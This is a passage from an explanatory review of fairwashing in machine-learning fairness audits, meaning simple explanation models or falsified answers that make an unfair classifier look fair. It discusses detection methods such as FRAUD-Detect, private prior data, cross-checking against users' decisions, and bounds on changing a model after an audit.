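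Their analysis of disclosure applies to explanations more directly. An auditor who receives documentation and can query the model catches neither hard nor soft manipulation. Access to the training data and code exposes hard manipulation, because the code reveals the edit. It doesn't expose soft manipulation, because the code does produce the chosen model. To catch that, the auditor also needs the developer to have registered a plan for the search in advance. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found no setting that requires such a plan.

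A bank that fairwashes with an explicit limit on unfairness leaves that limit in its code, where an auditor could find it. A more careful bank could train hundreds of ordinary explanations with different features and random seeds and publish the fairest, leaving nothing suspicious in its code. The lower end of the range roughly indicates how much fairer the bank could make its explanation look this way, but an auditor could show that the bank had departed from normal practice only if it had registered its search plan beforehand.

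Extra performance checks help a little. When Chou and colleagues required models to pass four more tests, including one for unequal treatment of groups, the share of reversible decisions at 1% tolerance fell from 38.4% to 22.9% on COMPAS and from 4.6% to 3.4% on Adult Income.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, reach a similar conclusion about counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval. A lender can avoid any explanation that mentions gender, then name a reasonable ranking rule that puts the chosen explanation first. Cherry-picking was hard to detect even with full access to the procedure, because its effect was often smaller than the ordinary variation among explanations. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust fixed, reproducible procedures more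 than detection after the fact.

An auditor could also examine the whole set instead of the one model the bank chose. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the set "the natural policy object", because institutions already produce many near-equal models during development, and auditors may query and compare them. They also study how the set changes when the data change slightly. Breiman had found that removing 2% or 3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. Hsu and colleagues prove that if two datasets of n people differ in at most K of them, every model in one dataset's Rashomon set also belongs to the other's once the tolerance rises by 2K/n. If ten people in a suing group of 1,000 were replaced, every model in the original set would still qualify if two more percentage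 points of disagreement with the black-box model were allowed. The theorem covers which models belong to the set, not how unfair they are, but it suggests that an auditor could recompute a range on slightly different people and expect a similar answer.

Publishing the whole set would create a privacy problem. In experiments with decision trees trained on data from 100 people, Hsu and colleagues could reconstruct the training data more accurately as they released more trees, especially trees that differed from each other. An explanation model's training data would be the suing group's records. Hsu and colleagues suggest that institutions keep the set internally and disclose representative models, but a dishonest bank could then choose which models count as representative. Publishing only the two ends of the range would probably reveal much less about individuals, and an auditor with the group's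 data and the bank's decisions could check both ends.

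## Detecting fairwashing in an audit

A fairwashed explanation can have high fidelity overall and still describe one group's decisions badly. In the bank example, the way to halve the gap with the fewest changed decisions was to change them only in the smaller group. At the end of their 2021 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues guessed that manipulated explanations might have low fidelity on particular subgroups, and that with enough honest and fairwashed examples one might train a classifier to tell them apart. In 2022 Shamsabadi and colleagues, including Aïvodji and Gambs, built FRAUD-Detect, a test that compares subgroups and needs no training examples.

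### Comparing errors between groups

To run FRAUD-Detect, an auditor needs the suing group's data, the group each person belongs to, the decisions they received, and a way to run the explanation model on them. The bank can keep its black-box model secret. The auditor treats the black-box model's decisions as the right answers and calculates two rates for each group:

- The true positive rate, T, is the share of people the black-box model approved whom the explanation model also approves.
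- The false positive rate, F, is the share of people the black-box model refused whom the explanation model approves.

With 1 − T and 1 − F, this makes four rates per group. The auditor compares the two groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

divergence = sum over the four rates of (rate in group 0) × ln(rate in group 0 ÷ rate in group 1)

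The divergence is zero when both groups have the same rates, and it grows as the rates move apart. If it exceeds a threshold, the auditor calls the explanation fairwashed.

To see why this could work, suppose the black-box model approves a share q of some group. The explanation model then approves

q × T + (1 − q) × F

of that group. A fairwasher wants these approval rates to be closer together than the real ones. The way to do it is to raise T or F in the group with fewer approvals, or lower them in the other group, and either change makes the groups' error rates differ.

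An explanation can also look too fair when the error rates are equal. If T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

gap shown = (T − F) × real gap

With T = 0.90, F = 0.05 and a real gap of 0.28, the explanation shows a gap of 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.238, even though nobody has tried to deceive. Every imperfect copy has T − F below 1, so ordinary copying errors shrink the gap. Shamsabadi and colleagues call this shrinkage irreducible and conclude that it is impossible to eliminate fairwashing completely while the black-box model is unfair.

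That conclusion depends on equal error rates, because unequal errors can restore the gap. The table uses the bank's approval rates, 30% in the smaller group and 58% in the larger one, to check this. T is 0.90 in both groups throughout, and the smaller group is group 0 in the divergence. The figures are illustrative and don't come from the 2022 paper.

| Explanation model | F, smaller group | F, larger group | Gap shown (real gap 0.28) | Divergence |
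| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal errors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.238 | 0 |
| Fairwashed | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.12 |
| Unequal errors that restore the gap | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.05 |

Overall fidelity is 92.7% for the model with equal errors and 88.7% for the fairwashed model. Within the smaller group, fidelity falls from 93.5% to 83.7%, which is much easier to notice, so the 2021 guess was sensible.

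The table also shows two weaknesses of the divergence. It is above zero even for the model that reproduces the gap exactly, because it measures how different the groups' errors are, regardless of whether they hide or reveal the gap. It also depends on which group the auditor lists first. Listing the larger group first lowers the fairwashed model's divergence from 0.12 to 0.08, so with a threshold of 0.1 the explanation would pass only in that order.

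### Where to set the threshold

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on COMPAS, Adult Income and Bank Marketing, and found that the divergence generally rose as the explanation's gap shrank, though by widely varying amounts. They report average divergences at "5%" and "50%" fairwashing, which apparently means the share of the gap removed. For logistic regressions that explain neural networks, the average rose from 0.143 to 0.231 on COMPAS and from 0.128 to 0.213 on Adult Income. On Bank Marketing it rose only from 0.042 to 0.049, which is less than the variation between runs.

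No single threshold works for all three datasets. A threshold of 0.1 would flag most of the barely altered explanations on COMPAS and miss nearly all the heavily altered ones on Bank Marketing. An auditor could instead train several honest explanations on the suing group's data and use their divergences as a baseline, though an unusual divergence would still not prove intent.

A company that knows about the detector can also look for explanations that will pass it. Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated such a company by extending FaiRS, the search over equally faithful explanations, with a cap on the divergence. On COMPAS, they used an AdaBoost model with a real gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company found an explanation that showed no gap and passed. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107.

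Gambs and colleagues call the detector robust because of such results, which seems too generous. The test does limit a dishonest company, but even the stricter threshold let the company halve the gap. That threshold would already flag many explanations that are close to honest, since logistic regressions explaining AdaBoost on COMPAS had an average divergence of 0.101 at 5% fairwashing.

### Measuring the gap directly

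A more basic objection to FRAUD-Detect is that an auditor who can run it already has everyone's decision and group, and needs nothing else to calculate the black-box model's statistical parity gap. For the bank's 1,000 applicants, counting approvals gives the gap of 28 percentage points, with a standard error of about three, so the auditor knows the real gap whatever gap the explanation model shows. Even the proof of the 2022 theorem treats the black-box model's gap as a given constant.

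In their introduction, Shamsabadi and colleagues reject a related proposal to detect fairwashing by comparing the explanation's gap with the black-box model's. They say this can't work because innocent design choices can also make the two gaps differ. They are right that a difference doesn't prove deception, as the fall from 0.28 to 0.238 shows. FRAUD-Detect can separate shrinkage caused by equal errors from shrinkage caused by treating the groups differently. But an honest simple model can also copy the black-box model less accurately for one group, for instance because that group is small, so the divergence doesn't prove intent either.

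The reply also does not answer the main objection. An auditor can tell whether the bank's decisions are unequal by examining the decisions themselves, and the bank's motives for choosing an explanation are a separate matter.

A misleading explanation can still do harm when people lack the data to measure a gap between groups. A rejected applicant usually knows only her own decision, so she may drop her complaint after reading a fair-looking set of rules. An auditor may have the decisions but no record of people's sex or race. If the suing group contains only refused applicants, the auditor needs data on others to measure a gap.

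The explanation matters most when the gap is already known and the dispute is about its cause. The bank might admit to a 28-point gap but attribute it entirely to differences in income and debt. An explanation model that doesn't use sex as a feature would support that defence. FRAUD-Detect can't test the claim because, like fidelity, it compares only decisions, so a model that reproduces every decision has a divergence of zero whichever features it uses.

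Work on other types of explanation comes closer to testing the grounds an explanation gives for a decision. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) study explanations that rank features by importance to a single decision. They check how well the top-ranked feature predicts the model's decisions for similar people in the real data. This check scored the correct explanation above the misleading one in all ten simulated attacks, but every attacked model relied on a protected feature alone, which makes the deception easier to spot. On Adult Income, Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that claimed to prefer counterfactual explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. A check of ten people found nothing wrong, but a check of 100 exposed eight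 cases.

### When the decisions themselves are false

Measuring the gap directly works only if the auditor has the company's real decisions. Customers can supply these by bringing their refusal letters. A regulator who sends test cases to the company's model may not get real decisions, because the company can use one model to answer the regulator and another for its customers. The auditor would then be checking the explanation against false data.

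One defence against fairwashing is for the auditor to know roughly what the company's answers should be. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that this fails if the company knows what the auditor expects, for example because the auditor relies on a public dataset. The company can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. They note that FRAUD-Detect has the same weakness, since the company knows what the auditor will compare.

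They propose that the auditor privately collect data on people whose true outcomes are known. If the company's answers disagree with those outcomes more often than a good model's would, the auditor suspects manipulation. The company can't see the private data, so its best strategy is to change as few answers as possible to remove the fairness gap. This is almost the same problem as training a fairwashed explanation.

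Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the defence on predictions of employment from US census data, with race as the protected attribute. They also tested it on predictions about photographs of celebrities, with gender as the protected attribute. Companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, often the model's entire gap. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 people to 5,000, the unfairness a company could hide fell to zero in only one of four settings, predicting whether a celebrity was smiling.

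That task is easy, so good models make few mistakes and altered answers stand out. On a harder task, the auditor has to tolerate many errors, and the company can hide its changes among them. Private data would therefore probably offer little protection on a dataset like COMPAS, where even the neural network was often wrong. The method cannot detect fairwashing if the private outcomes show no gap between the groups, because removing the gap from the company's answers then brings them closer to what the auditor expects. The analysis also assumes that an honest company's model always meets the auditor's expectations. In practice, an honest company with a poor model could come under suspicion.

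### Checking against another source

An auditor who compares the company's answers with the decisions it gave real users doesn't need to know the true outcomes. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, revised March 2026), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues compare the interface a company provides for auditors with the one its customers use. They show that an auditor who sees only the auditors' interface can't detect manipulation that satisfies the fairness rule, however many queries they send, because the answers look exactly like those of a fair company.

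The two sources rarely match perfectly. For example, an ordinary user's job application may include a name but no gender, so the auditor has to guess the gender and will sometimes be wrong. The auditor therefore suspects manipulation only when there are more mismatches than such errors would cause.

In an experiment on Adult Income, the researchers guessed gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. When answering the auditor, the simulated company changed 32% of women's rejections to approvals, enough to make it look compliant. The auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks and detected the manipulation 70% of the time. With about 340 cross-checks, it detected the manipulation every time.

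The 70% figure is hard to reproduce from the published formula. With 127 checks, the formula predicts about seven mismatches for an honest company and about 43 for the manipulating one. The threshold for raising an alarm is about 12, so detection should be almost certain. The exact percentage deserves little weight, but the reason for using another source doesn't depend on it.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add two conditions. The auditor must independently estimate how accurate the matching is, because a company that supplied the estimate could exaggerate the expected errors and hide its manipulation among them. The company must also be unable to tell the auditor from ordinary users. Complainants who pool their decision letters would easily meet the second condition, since the bank sent those letters before any audit began.

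Access to the model's internal calculations may also help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained neural networks to spot the substitutions. Access to internals mattered most for this task, and the layers nearest the input helped the most, presumably because they still carry a recognizable trace of it. More queries and computing power mattered more than deeper access for estimating a fairness gap from honest answers. An auditor who doubts the answers therefore has a stronger reason to ask for internals than one who only wants a more precise estimate of the gap, provided the internals are genuine.

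### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also answer every query truthfully and change its model later. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, ask how much worse the gap can become if the new model has to keep the same decisions only for the people the auditor checked. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B the number the auditor can check, and s the size of the larger group. Against a company that can use any model it likes, even the best choice of people to check leaves room for the gap to grow by at least

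(N − B) ÷ s

or zero if B is larger than N.

In the bank example, the company could widen the gap by approving the 252 people it refused in the larger group of 600 and refusing the 120 it approved in the smaller one, so N = 372. If the auditor checks 100 people, the gap can still grow by at least (372 − 100) ÷ 600 = 0.45, from 0.28 to 0.73. The auditor would have to check all 372 to bring the bound down to zero.

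This worst case is strange because the bank would have to reverse hundreds of decisions without considering who is likely to repay. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary logistic regressions on COMPAS, it could widen the gap very little once auditors checked more than about 50 people. The bound is a good reason to repeat audits after a model changes, but it doesn't give a good estimate of what a typical company would do.

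### Documented cases

The real cases in this literature involve inconsistent platform data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite problems with data that Meta gave to researchers, and differences in how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during a study. In their work on two sources, they cite discrepancies between TikTok's official and public data interfaces during the 2024 European elections. Such discrepancies can come from mistakes as well as deliberate manipulation.

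None of these cases involves a company that trained a simple explanation model to make an unfair model look fair. The fairwashing papers demonstrate that attack only in experiments and say that a company could use it. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that companies don't do this, because outsiders seldom have access to the decisions they would need to check an explanation.
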